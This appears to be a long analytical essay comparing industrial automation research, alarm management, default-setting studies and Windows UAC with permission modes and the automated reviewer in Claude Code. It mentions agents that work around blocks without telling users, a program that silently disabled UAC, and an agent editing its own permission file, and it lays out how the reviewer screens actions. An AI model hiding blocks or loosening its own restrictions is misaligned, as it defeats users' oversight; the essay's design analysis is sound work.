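Two partly automated plants can give their operators very different jobs. In one, the computer might find and explain a fault, let the operator pick a response, and then carry it out. In the other, the computer might choose the response but leave a technician to turn the valves.

Permission modes often work this way too. An agent that reads files freely but asks before it runs a command has a high level of automation for gathering information and a lower one for acting. Parasuraman and colleagues also offered the model as an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. Choosing that way requires evidence about how people perform at each level.

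### The hardest interventions and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that when a plant automates all four functions and keeps an operator to watch, that operator may have a harder job than one who runs the process by hand. She pointed out that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, with little thought to whether those tasks make a sensible job.

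When the cooling fails in a way that the computer can't handle, the operator has to take over. But manual control skills fade without use, especially the timing and size of adjustments. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting in a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of watching the computer run the process, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own adjustments.

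The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get this feel, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Requiring a written log helps little, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company installed the computer because it controls the process better than a person can, so even an attentive operator cannot check each decision as it happens. At most, the operator can judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

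Bainbridge's remedies add expense or reduce efficiency. Operators could run the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. The computer could work in a way and at a speed that people can follow, even if other methods would be technically better. If shutting down is cheap and simple, the plant should do it automatically. Bainbridge also thought that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault can hide it until the process is beyond control. The most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

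The paper is five pages of argument backed by a modest number of studies. One of them, by Ephrath in 1980, suggests that conscientious supervision can hurt performance. Operators did worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

Software agents avoid part of the problem because a stopped agent can usually wait while its user catches up. Hidden failure is a bigger worry. In the fully autonomous example from Feng and colleagues, the agent works around whatever blocks it, so a user who reads only the finished report may never learn that it was blocked.

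### Eighteen experiments on more and less automation

Bainbridge's argument implies that more automation should help while the machine works and hurt when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In 2014, Linda Onnasch of the Technical University of Berlin and colleagues tested it by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it automated a given function to a higher level, or if it automated later functions such as deciding and acting.

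Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, treating any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from +1, when the two rankings agree completely, to −1, when one reverses the other. If an experiment had three degrees of automation and only the highest produced a significantly better result, tau would be about +0.82.

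| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when automation failed and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state a system is in and where it is heading. The measure also included errors that suggest a lack of it, such as following bad advice from the machine.

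The benefit to routine performance is the best-supported result. The takeover result is weaker but consistent with what Bainbridge would expect, since performance was worse at higher degrees of automation in five of the nine experiments. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four, and the average effect was not statistically significant. Situation awareness fell in five of 11 experiments and rose in two.

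Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the losses begin when automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that line, the average tau for routine performance rose to +0.68, and for takeover it dropped to −0.90. Their explanation is that choosing an action keeps a person aware of the situation, so someone who no longer chooses is less ready to take over. In the reactor example, a computer that diagnoses the failing pump would reduce the operator's readiness only slightly, but one that also picks the response would reduce it much more.

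The −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of those six experiments measured takeover, and the same Berlin group ran both. Tau also measures how consistently results point in one direction, not how large the losses were, so a one-second delay and a one-minute delay would count the same if both were statistically significant.

If the boundary is real, it is a problem for permission prompts. A prompt appears after the agent has chosen an action, so the user can only approve or reject that choice. A vendor that wanted to preserve the user's ability to take over would have to involve the user earlier, perhaps by asking which of several approaches to try. Onnasch and colleagues also found no threshold below which adding automation was safe. Each increase seemed to add some risk when a person had to take over.

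### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Halden Reactor Project, who had spent about twenty years on realistic simulator studies, doubted that the results would apply to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they looked separately at the four experiments that did not use students. More automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, worsened it for military personnel in a drone simulation, and made no difference in the other two experiments. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none of those found an effect. These results give little support to a general law, but they are also weak evidence against one because only the study of air traffic controllers measured takeover.

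In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The crews ran test procedures on a pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerized procedure system. In the failure scenario, a valve did not close. More automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. Situation awareness went up with more automation, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

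*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who conducted the meta-analysis, points out that the valve had failed but the procedure system had not. A working system that helps crews deal with faults could easily improve their handling of a stuck valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the system itself stops working or suggests a wrong step. This objection seems right, and it matters for agents. An agent that helps a developer through a server outage is like the procedure system in the study. Cautious defaults are meant to guard against failures by the agent itself, such as deleting the server, and the simulator study did not include any failure of that kind.

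The other objections from Wickens and colleagues vary in strength. The study measured situation awareness by asking crews which plant readings were important, but a well-trained operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study also had no measure of routine performance, and with eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, it might have missed a real loss. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight than Jamieson and Skraaning gave them, but people's impressions of their own readiness are a poor substitute for measuring how well they take over. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the effect holds for professionals in complex plants.

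*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested displays that show operators what the automation is doing, which should reduce their loss of awareness. The displays helped when the automation controlled individual components, but the benefit did not reappear in an experiment where the automation took over the steps of a procedure. Skraaning and Jamieson advised caution about extending the principle to "agent-oriented automation". An AI agent working through a long task is closer to the procedure case, so a detailed activity log may help its user less than the component results suggest.

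### Do levels help anyone design a system?

Besides disputing one effect, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that the levels approach as a whole had failed to produce reliable predictions after more than 65 years of work, counting from the earliest lists that divided tasks between people and machines. They suspected that the concept was at fault and that finer levels and more data would not fix it. They titled a 2018 talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, which suggests how far they had moved from the mainstream view.

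Their practical examples are more persuasive than their general complaint. A US Federal Aviation Administration working group found that several airlines had written policies around a strict hierarchy of automation levels, then revised the policies after using them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system on and off in different combinations, which can't be ranked in a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, Clinton Chapman of the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone in the room found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

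Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could answer some of the doubts about its use in design. The airline case favours the four-function model over the single scale because the model lets each function have its own level. But it doesn't help with some questions Jamieson and Skraaning faced in their work on highly automated nuclear plants. They had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or one that coordinates the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should talk to it. Anyone deploying a team of AI agents faces much the same choices, and assigning each agent an autonomy level won't settle them.

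Liu and colleagues rate the risk of AI agents by combining the autonomy level, based on the five user roles from Feng and colleagues, with twelve other scores, including whether an action is reversible, how many people it could affect and how sensitive the data are. An agent is high-risk if it has the highest autonomy level or the worst score on any one of the twelve. So an agent that can take irreversible actions is high-risk even if a person approves every step. Liu and colleagues illustrate the framework with an example and have not shown that its tiers predict accidents, but it fits the evidence better than a rule based on autonomy level alone.

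### Alarm limits as a budget for interruptions

A more practical lesson from industrial plants concerns how often a machine should interrupt a person. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. For hours afterwards, liquid hydrocarbons flowed into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. About 20 tonnes escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Too many alarms had high priority, so the operators could not pick out the ones that mattered. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* still lists the investigation as its key incident report.

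Plants other than Milford Haven have also overloaded their operators with alarms. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators normally dealt with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day. Investigators of one incident there counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute.

Industry bodies responded with numerical limits. The best known come from a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published in 1999. The fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on the EEMUA guide and a US standard to define an alarm flood. Emerson, which sells control systems, gives typical targets and the values at which a plant should act.

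| Measure, per operator | Limit or target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average in steady operation | No more than 1 alarm in 10 minutes | EEMUA |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 alarms | EEMUA |
| Start of an alarm flood | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes | IChemE |
| End of an alarm flood | Fewer than 5 alarms in 10 minutes | IChemE |
| Time spent in flood | Under 1%; act above 5% | Emerson |
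| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5%; act above 15% | Emerson |
| Share from the ten most frequent alarms | Under 1% to about 5%; act above 20% | Emerson |

The Milford Haven operators were receiving alarms at 25 times the rate that now defines an alarm flood. Sources differ on the acceptable rate during normal operation. Emerson's target allows up to two alarms in ten minutes, twice the EEMUA average. Both figures are working benchmarks, and human attention is unlikely to fail at one exact alarm rate.

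Each alarm may look sensible when someone proposes it, but a plant that has reached its alarm limit has to remove one before it adds another. Engineers can choose which to keep by using IChemE's definition of an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. By that definition, a message that never leads to action belongs in a log. The equivalent for an agent would be a prompt that users approve every time, and the ten most frequent prompts would be a good place to start looking.

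The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that getting down to the limits may mean cutting alarms by an order of magnitude, and that organizations struggle to do this without making operators less aware of the plant.

Even a well-managed alarm is only a limited safeguard. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* describes a "low integrity" class of safety alarm, which relies on an operator taking the right action and reduces risk by a factor of ten at most. In the earlier cost rule, that corresponds to a catch rate of at most 90%, the figure used there for an attentive user. A vendor would need good evidence to assume that people clicking through permission prompts do as well.

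The plant limits need some adjustment for agents. Diagnosing an alarm may take several minutes, but a user can often judge a proposed command in seconds, so more than six prompts an hour is probably manageable. But an agent that asks every 30 seconds produces 20 prompts in ten minutes, twice the threshold for a flood. The plant limits apply to each operator, however many machines that person oversees. A developer running four agents that each ask every two minutes would also face 20 prompts in ten minutes, while a vendor testing one agent at a time would count only five.

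## Preset choices and repeated prompts: retirement saving and Windows User Account Control

A vendor that ships an agent with a cautious default relies on users to leave the setting alone and keep reading the prompts it produces. Economists have spent about 25 years measuring how strongly people stick with preset choices, mostly in retirement saving, where the stakes are high and employers keep good records. Security researchers have measured whether people keep reading repeated prompts. With Windows Vista, Microsoft had trouble both with users changing the default and with users not reading the prompts.

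### Automatic enrollment

*The Power of Suggestion* (Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, 2001), the best-known study of a default, looked at a large US company that offered its staff a 401(k), a retirement account that employees pay into from their salaries. The company matched part of what they put in. At first, employees had to sign up. From April 1998, the company enrolled new hires automatically unless they opted out, putting 3% of their pay into a low-risk fund. By mid-1999, 49% of the people hired in the year before the change were in the plan, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after it, although the later group had mostly had less time to decide.

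The default also influenced how much people saved. About three-quarters of the participants hired after the change contributed exactly 3% of their pay, compared with 12% of the participants hired the year before. The company matched contributions up to 6% of pay, so many of them gave up part of the match.

*Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues) reviews similar cases, including a US chemical company that raised its default from 3% to 6%. The share of employees contributing 6% rose from 24% to 49%, and the share still at 3% fell from 28% to 4%. But the share contributing more than 6% also fell, from 41% to 30%, so the new default apparently led some people to contribute less, even as it led others to contribute more. A default permission mode could easily have similarly mixed effects, slowing down users who would have chosen a looser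 setting and exposing those who would have chosen a stricter one to more risk.

### Why people keep what they are given

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three explanations for why people keep a default. Keeping it takes less effort than switching, people read it as a recommendation from whoever chose it, and they treat it as something they already have, so switching feels like giving something up. New users of a coding agent might keep the starting mode for any of these reasons, and many probably keep it because they assume the vendor knows which mode is safe.

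A meta-analysis pooled 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in versions of the same choice, covering 73,675 people. On average, preselecting an option moved choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, this was about 27 percentage points.

Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a significant effect in the expected direction, ten found no significant effect, and in two the default backfired. Nearly all of this variation came from real differences between studies rather than chance. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and worse for environmental choices. A new default could therefore shift behavior by much more or much less than the average of 27 points.

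Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two people rate how strongly each study's design drew on each explanation. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, but ease made no measurable difference. This last result is weak evidence against effort as a cause, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch.

In a randomized experiment reported in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% employer match. Follow-up tests suggested that people stayed with the default because they procrastinated and because thinking through different savings scenarios took mental effort. The effort that matters therefore seems to be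 the thinking rather than the paperwork. Changing an agent's permission mode may take one keystroke, but working out what each mode lets the agent do takes much longer.

### The effect shrinks with time

Later research has made automatic enrollment look less powerful. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) used data from more than 100 US plans and a British panel. It found the gains reported in earlier research after 12 months, but by 36 months the average increase in saving was modest. A one-time switching cost of about $250, lower than earlier estimates, was enough to explain the pattern.

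Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, an approach early studies encouraged, gave an increase in saving of 2.6% of income. When they followed what people did over time, the estimate fell to 0.6%. The economist Jonathan Reuter adds in a review that people financed some of the extra saving with debt.

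Part of that drop has no counterpart in software. Employees changed jobs, lost employer contributions they had not yet earned the right to keep, and cashed out 42% of their balances when they left. But two of the causes could well apply to agents. People without a default often raised their contributions on their own, which narrowed the gap between the groups, and many people refused the automatic increases. In a wider sample of 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first annual increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.

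### Where defaults lose their hold

A default also has less effect when it is far from what people want and they know it. Beshears and colleagues studied a British firm that enrolled new staff at 12% of pay, although it matched only contributions above 12%. After a year, 25% of employees were still at the default contribution rate, compared with roughly half in plans with lower defaults. Yet 66% had kept the default investment fund. Most people have a much better idea of how much pay they can spare than of which fund to choose.

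The employees who stayed at 12% earned about a third less, on average, than the pattern among their colleagues would predict. The default did not seem to suit them particularly well, and Beshears and colleagues concluded that lower-paid staff faced higher barriers to making an active choice. The study covers one firm and has no comparison group, but it gives vendors reason to worry that the users who keep an unsuitable permission mode may be those least able to judge it, while experts quickly change theirs.

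*The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments in which preselecting an option helped when people had to decide quickly but made little or no difference when they had more time. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite work showing that defaults are also weaker when people distrust whoever set them.

Most of these studies concern choices that people make once and then hardly notice. People are less likely to keep a default that annoys them every day, as early lane-keeping systems showed. User Account Control in Windows Vista was a much more widely used default that also annoyed people with repeated prompts.

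### Vista asks permission

Microsoft released Vista to the public in January 2007 with User Account Control (UAC). Most people had been running Windows with full administrator rights, so any program they started could change the system. Under UAC, programs ran with ordinary rights even when the user was an administrator. If a program needed more, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to approve or cancel. The dimmed screen was a separate "secure desktop", which kept malicious software from faking the prompt or clicking on it.

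The prompts were aimed partly at software companies, since a program that demanded administrator rights unnecessarily would now irritate its own customers. That part of the plan seems to have worked. In *User Account Control*, an October 2008 post, Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, reports that the number of programs and tasks producing prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149. In Vista's first months, users met at least one prompt in 50% of sessions, with a session ending when the user logged off or after a day. By the first service pack (SP1), that had fallen to 33%, although some of the decline reflects people finishing the setup of new computers. Windows itself still caused about 40% of the prompts.

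Less encouragingly, home users with administrator rights approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% in SP1. Fathi worried that people saw so many prompts that they were answering out of habit.

The approval rate is a poor measure of how attentive users were. If one prompt in a hundred concerned something the user did not want, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of prompts, and a user who clicked yes to everything would approve 100%. By that standard, 89% is surprisingly low, and some of the refusals may have come from people puzzled by a prompt for something they had asked for. The relevant measure for safety is the share of unwanted actions that users refused, which Microsoft did not publish.

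In a lab study that Fathi describes, only 13% of participants could give specific details of why they were seeing a UAC prompt, and some did not remember seeing one at all. With redesigned prompts that showed where a file had come from and whether Windows had verified its publisher, 83% could explain the reason. The second figure probably overstates how many people would understand the prompts in ordinary use, since people pay more attention in a usability lab than when they are trying to install a printer. Still, the wording of a prompt made a large difference to whether people understood it.

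Millions of people found UAC annoying, but most left it on. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) disputes the account of a magazine editor who had called it the worst feature ever and written that most users turned it off almost at once. At a security conference that April, Microsoft's David Cross said that 88% of the users who shared data with the company still had it on. Fathi admits that the off switch was hard to find, which must have helped keep that number high. Vista also offered no middle setting, so a user who wanted fewer prompts had to turn them all off.

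### A quieter default in Windows 7

For the next version of Windows, Microsoft added two intermediate settings. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* lists the four positions on the new slider:

1. Always notify, which was how Vista behaved.
2. Notify only when programs try to make changes, and not when the user changes Windows settings.
3. The same, but without the secure desktop.
4. Never notify.

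Microsoft made the second position the default. Before choosing it for the public test version, the company tested it on users of an early build, giving half of them the new setting and half "Always notify" (DeVaan, *Update on UAC*). Users found UAC irritating once they saw more than two prompts in a session, a far lower limit than the alarm rates plant operators are expected to handle. About 15% of sessions had more than two prompts with "Always notify", compared with about 4% under the new setting. Malware infections did not differ meaningfully between the groups.

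Few vendors have published such a comparison for a permission default, so this one deserves some credit. But DeVaan doesn't give the number of users or the length of the test. Infections are rare enough that a small or short trial would probably have missed a real difference, so the test is much better evidence about irritation than about safety.

In January 2009 the blogger Long Zheng pointed out that the UAC slider was itself a Windows setting, so changing it under the new default produced no prompt, as The Register's *Windows 7 UAC shutoff 'bug' leaves Microsoft unmoved* (2009) reported. Zheng and a colleague, Rafael Rivera, wrote a program that imitated a few keystrokes to turn UAC off without asking the user, and could then restart the computer with full administrator rights. As an easy fix, Zheng proposed requiring a prompt whenever the UAC setting changed.

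Microsoft first replied that the behavior was "by design". DeVaan argued that it was not a vulnerability, because malicious software would already have to be running on the computer and could only have got there with the user's consent. He added that clever malware avoids actions that trigger a prompt. Readers were unconvinced. Many liked the new default and wanted only one addition, a prompt when something tried to change it. Most people would move the slider once at most, so that prompt would rarely interrupt them.

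Microsoft soon changed its position. In *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up*, DeVaan and Steven Sinofsky announced that moving the slider would require confirmation, and compared this to having to enter an old password before setting a new one. The critics were right, because the choice of default hardly matters if a program can quietly loosen its own restrictions. The same would be true of a coding agent that could edit its own permission file without asking.

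A broader objection was that Windows 7, to cut down on prompts, silently approved requests from many of its own components, which other software could hijack. Russinovich conceded this in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* in July 2009, but argued that the new default was no less secure than Vista's because malware could also exploit prompted approvals, for example by swapping the file a user was about to approve. He wrote that UAC's main purpose was to get people and programs used to working without administrator rights, and that the vast majority of users did not read the prompt anyway. His reply is persuasive that Vista's prompts were a weak barrier, but less so that removing some of them did no harm.

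Microsoft has since built an option that reverses this compromise. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* describes a Windows 11 feature that requires the user to authorize every administrator action. Microsoft says on its Windows blog that it removed the silent approvals because malware could exploit them. SpecterOps' *Administrator Protection Review* (2025) quotes Microsoft's warning that users will notice more prompts. Microsoft's documentation says that the feature makes the step up to administrator rights a security boundary, but Brink, in *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, says that it is not formally classified as one. Brink also says that the feature is rolling out switched off, so users who want it have to turn it on, and the research on defaults suggests that few home users will.

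### What repetition does to a warning

Fathi was worried about what psychologists call habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Approval fatigue is at least partly habituation. In a 2015 study, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues at Brigham Young University repeatedly showed people security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and kept falling with further exposures.

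This suggests that people take in less of a familiar prompt, rather than reading it and then deciding to ignore it, so telling users to be more careful is unlikely to help much. But lower brain activity could also mean that people recognize a familiar image more efficiently, so the scans alone do not show that anyone behaves less safely.

Vance, Anderson and colleagues addressed that gap in 2018 by scanning participants and tracking their eye movements over five working days. Attention to the warnings declined over the week, although it partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones, and they heeded the warnings less and less over time.

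Warnings that changed their appearance kept their effect considerably better in both studies. Varying the appearance is an easy remedy, but if the real prompt looks different each time, users may find it harder to spot an attacker's imitation. The overnight recovery suggests the simpler remedy of showing fewer prompts.

### Warnings that people heed

Evidence from web browsers suggests that prompts can still work even though people may get used to them. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published *Alice in Warningland*, a study of more than 25 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to real users. People continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's.

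Results were more mixed for warnings about a website's security certificate, which browsers use to check the site's identity and encrypt the connection. Firefox users continued past a third of these warnings and Chrome users past 70%. Both browsers were warning about much the same problem, so much of the gap seems likely to come from the design of the warnings. Firefox's warning took more clicks to dismiss. Firefox also remembered a user's exception for a site by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on later visits, which gave Chrome users more chances to get used to it. The study could not fully separate these causes, and the two browsers may also attract different people.

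Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, making the safe choice the prominent button and putting the option to proceed behind an extra step, so that the prompt in effect contained a default. Felt and colleagues reported in 2015 that substantially more people turned back with the new design, even though most still did not understand the warning well.

Akhawe and Felt's results don't transfer directly to permission prompts. A malware warning is rare and usually correct, and the right response is nearly always to leave. A UAC prompt usually follows something the user has just tried to do, and the right answer is nearly always yes. The same goes for most commands a coding agent proposes. Correctly approving 200 of these in a row trains a person to click "approve". Better wording would help, but a vendor would get closer to the browser results by prompting only when there is a serious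 chance the user should refuse.

### Inertia and habit

Many users never get around to changing a default, so the vendor's choice stays in effect, especially among users who know too little to judge it. That is a reason to choose a cautious default. But if the cautious default works by asking the user, it protects less once people answer the repeated prompts out of habit, which is a reason to ask less.

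Most Windows Vista users kept the strict default setting of User Account Control (UAC), and most approved nearly every prompt. A company looking only at how many people had left UAC on would have counted it a success. Agent vendors could make the same mistake, though some of their users will instead loosen their settings as they gain experience. To find out whether the prompts protect anyone, a vendor would have to measure how often users refuse actions they should refuse, for instance by occasionally proposing a harmless test action that exceeds the user's request.

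The conflict is smaller when a default restricts an agent without prompting the user. For example, a sandbox can keep an agent out of a user's personal files. Most people will leave it on out of inertia, and it works as well on the thousandth command as on the first. They may still get annoyed and turn it off when it blocks something they need. Intermediate settings like those in Windows 7 help because a frustrated user can move down a level instead of turning off every restriction.

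## Claude Code: from approving each action to automatic review

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most users for approval before nearly every file change and shell command, much as Windows Vista did before administrator actions. Anthropic has since made automatic review the default, first on some plans and then much more widely. It published far more evidence for this change than Microsoft did for making Windows 7 prompt less often by default, though all the evidence comes from Anthropic or firms it hired.

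### Six permission modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes and suggests a use for each.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working folder, and a few other actions | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | The above, plus file edits and common file commands such as moving and copying | Code the user is reviewing anyway |
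| Plan | Reading, plus commands the automated reviewer approves | Exploring code before changing it |
| Auto | Everything, subject to the automated reviewer | Long tasks, fewer prompts |
| Don't ask | Reading and tools approved in advance; Claude Code refuses anything else that would prompt | Locked-down scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no reviewer | Isolated containers and virtual machines only |

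Users and organizations can add their own rules. An allow rule lets a kind of command run without a prompt, an ask rule always triggers a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command. Ask and deny rules apply even in bypass mode. In that mode, Claude Code also stops before a few especially destructive deletions, unless the user has turned that check off.

### How the default changed during 2026

Auto mode began as an option for a small group. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, it was available in March only on Team plans and only after an administrator approved it. Everyone else had to approve each file write and shell command, unless they had loosened their settings. Anthropic described it as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. The main change came in August, with Anthropic's *Auto mode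 is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These were the main steps:

- 16 April: Anthropic offered auto mode to Max subscribers using its Opus 4.7 model.
- 14 August: Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people paying through the API still had to opt in.
- 28 September: Anthropic made it the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, starting with version 2.1.283.
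- 22 October: Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans.

After the August change, users who had set their own default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, and defaults set by organizations stayed in place. The change therefore mostly affected people who had never chosen a mode. Research on retirement saving suggests that many of them will keep the default they are given.

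Scripted runs may have nobody to answer a prompt. On 29 September, Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for some of them, including those running through other companies' cloud services, but on 16 October it returned them to the ask-first mode. The changelog gives no reason. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked Anthropic's documentation on 12 November and found that scripted runs started in Manual mode and that a code repository's own settings could not switch a user into auto mode. The restriction on repository settings matters because people often run Claude Code on repositories that strangers wrote.

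The mode names can also be confusing. In early July, Anthropic renamed the ask-first mode from "default" to "Manual". Manual is no longer the default mode, but configuration files still accept the old name, so a user who writes "default" in one gets Manual.

### What people did when Claude Code asked

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published when the mode was still optional, reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. It did not explain the rise, which could reflect less attention, fewer bad proposals or a different mix of users. As with User Account Control, a high approval rate is weak evidence that users are careless.

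Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic treats this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely, which is probably right. But someone may also reject a safe plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, while few people have a preference between two safe commands that do the same job.

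Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify decisions in about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Permission prompts cover execution decisions, which users have mostly handed over to the agent. Reviewing a plan involves users while they are still choosing an approach, which the experiments on automation suggest may help them stay aware of what is going on. But a plan seldom lists every command, so approving one offers little protection if the agent later departs from it.

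Many users also avoided the prompts by writing allow rules. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had such a rule for shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python. A rule that allows every Python command is nearly as broad, since a Python script can delete files or send them over the network. Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule had largely switched off the protection.

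By the same account, 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The cautious default therefore protected far fewer people than one would expect of a default.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, while Manual mode was still the default, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users who had reached about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

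Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

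That explanation is plausible, but the figures do not follow a typical user over time. Anthropic published the analysis on 18 February 2026 and covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Anthropic also notes that some of the increase may come from people gradually adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

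People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but stopping a dangerous action was not among the five main reasons Anthropic lists, so the interruptions don't measure how often people catch dangerous actions.

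Outside data suggest that people do much of their correcting after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5–5.2% of turns, depending on how they were working, but pushed back on the result after about 46% of their prompts. Correcting afterward works well for code, which the user can change again, but not for a deleted database.

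### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic calls the reviewer in auto mode a classifier, and the first published version used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many actions never reach it. Anthropic describes the sequence, which works roughly as follows:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. It ignores any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for every Python command, while auto mode is on.
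2. Tools on a fixed allowlist run immediately. These cannot change anything, and include reading files and searching text.
3. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
4. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast first pass answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
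5. If the first pass flags the action, the model gets the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. The action runs if this second pass clears it.
6. If the block stands, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, without trying to get around the block.

After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If a script started the session and nobody is there to ask, Claude Code ends the process.

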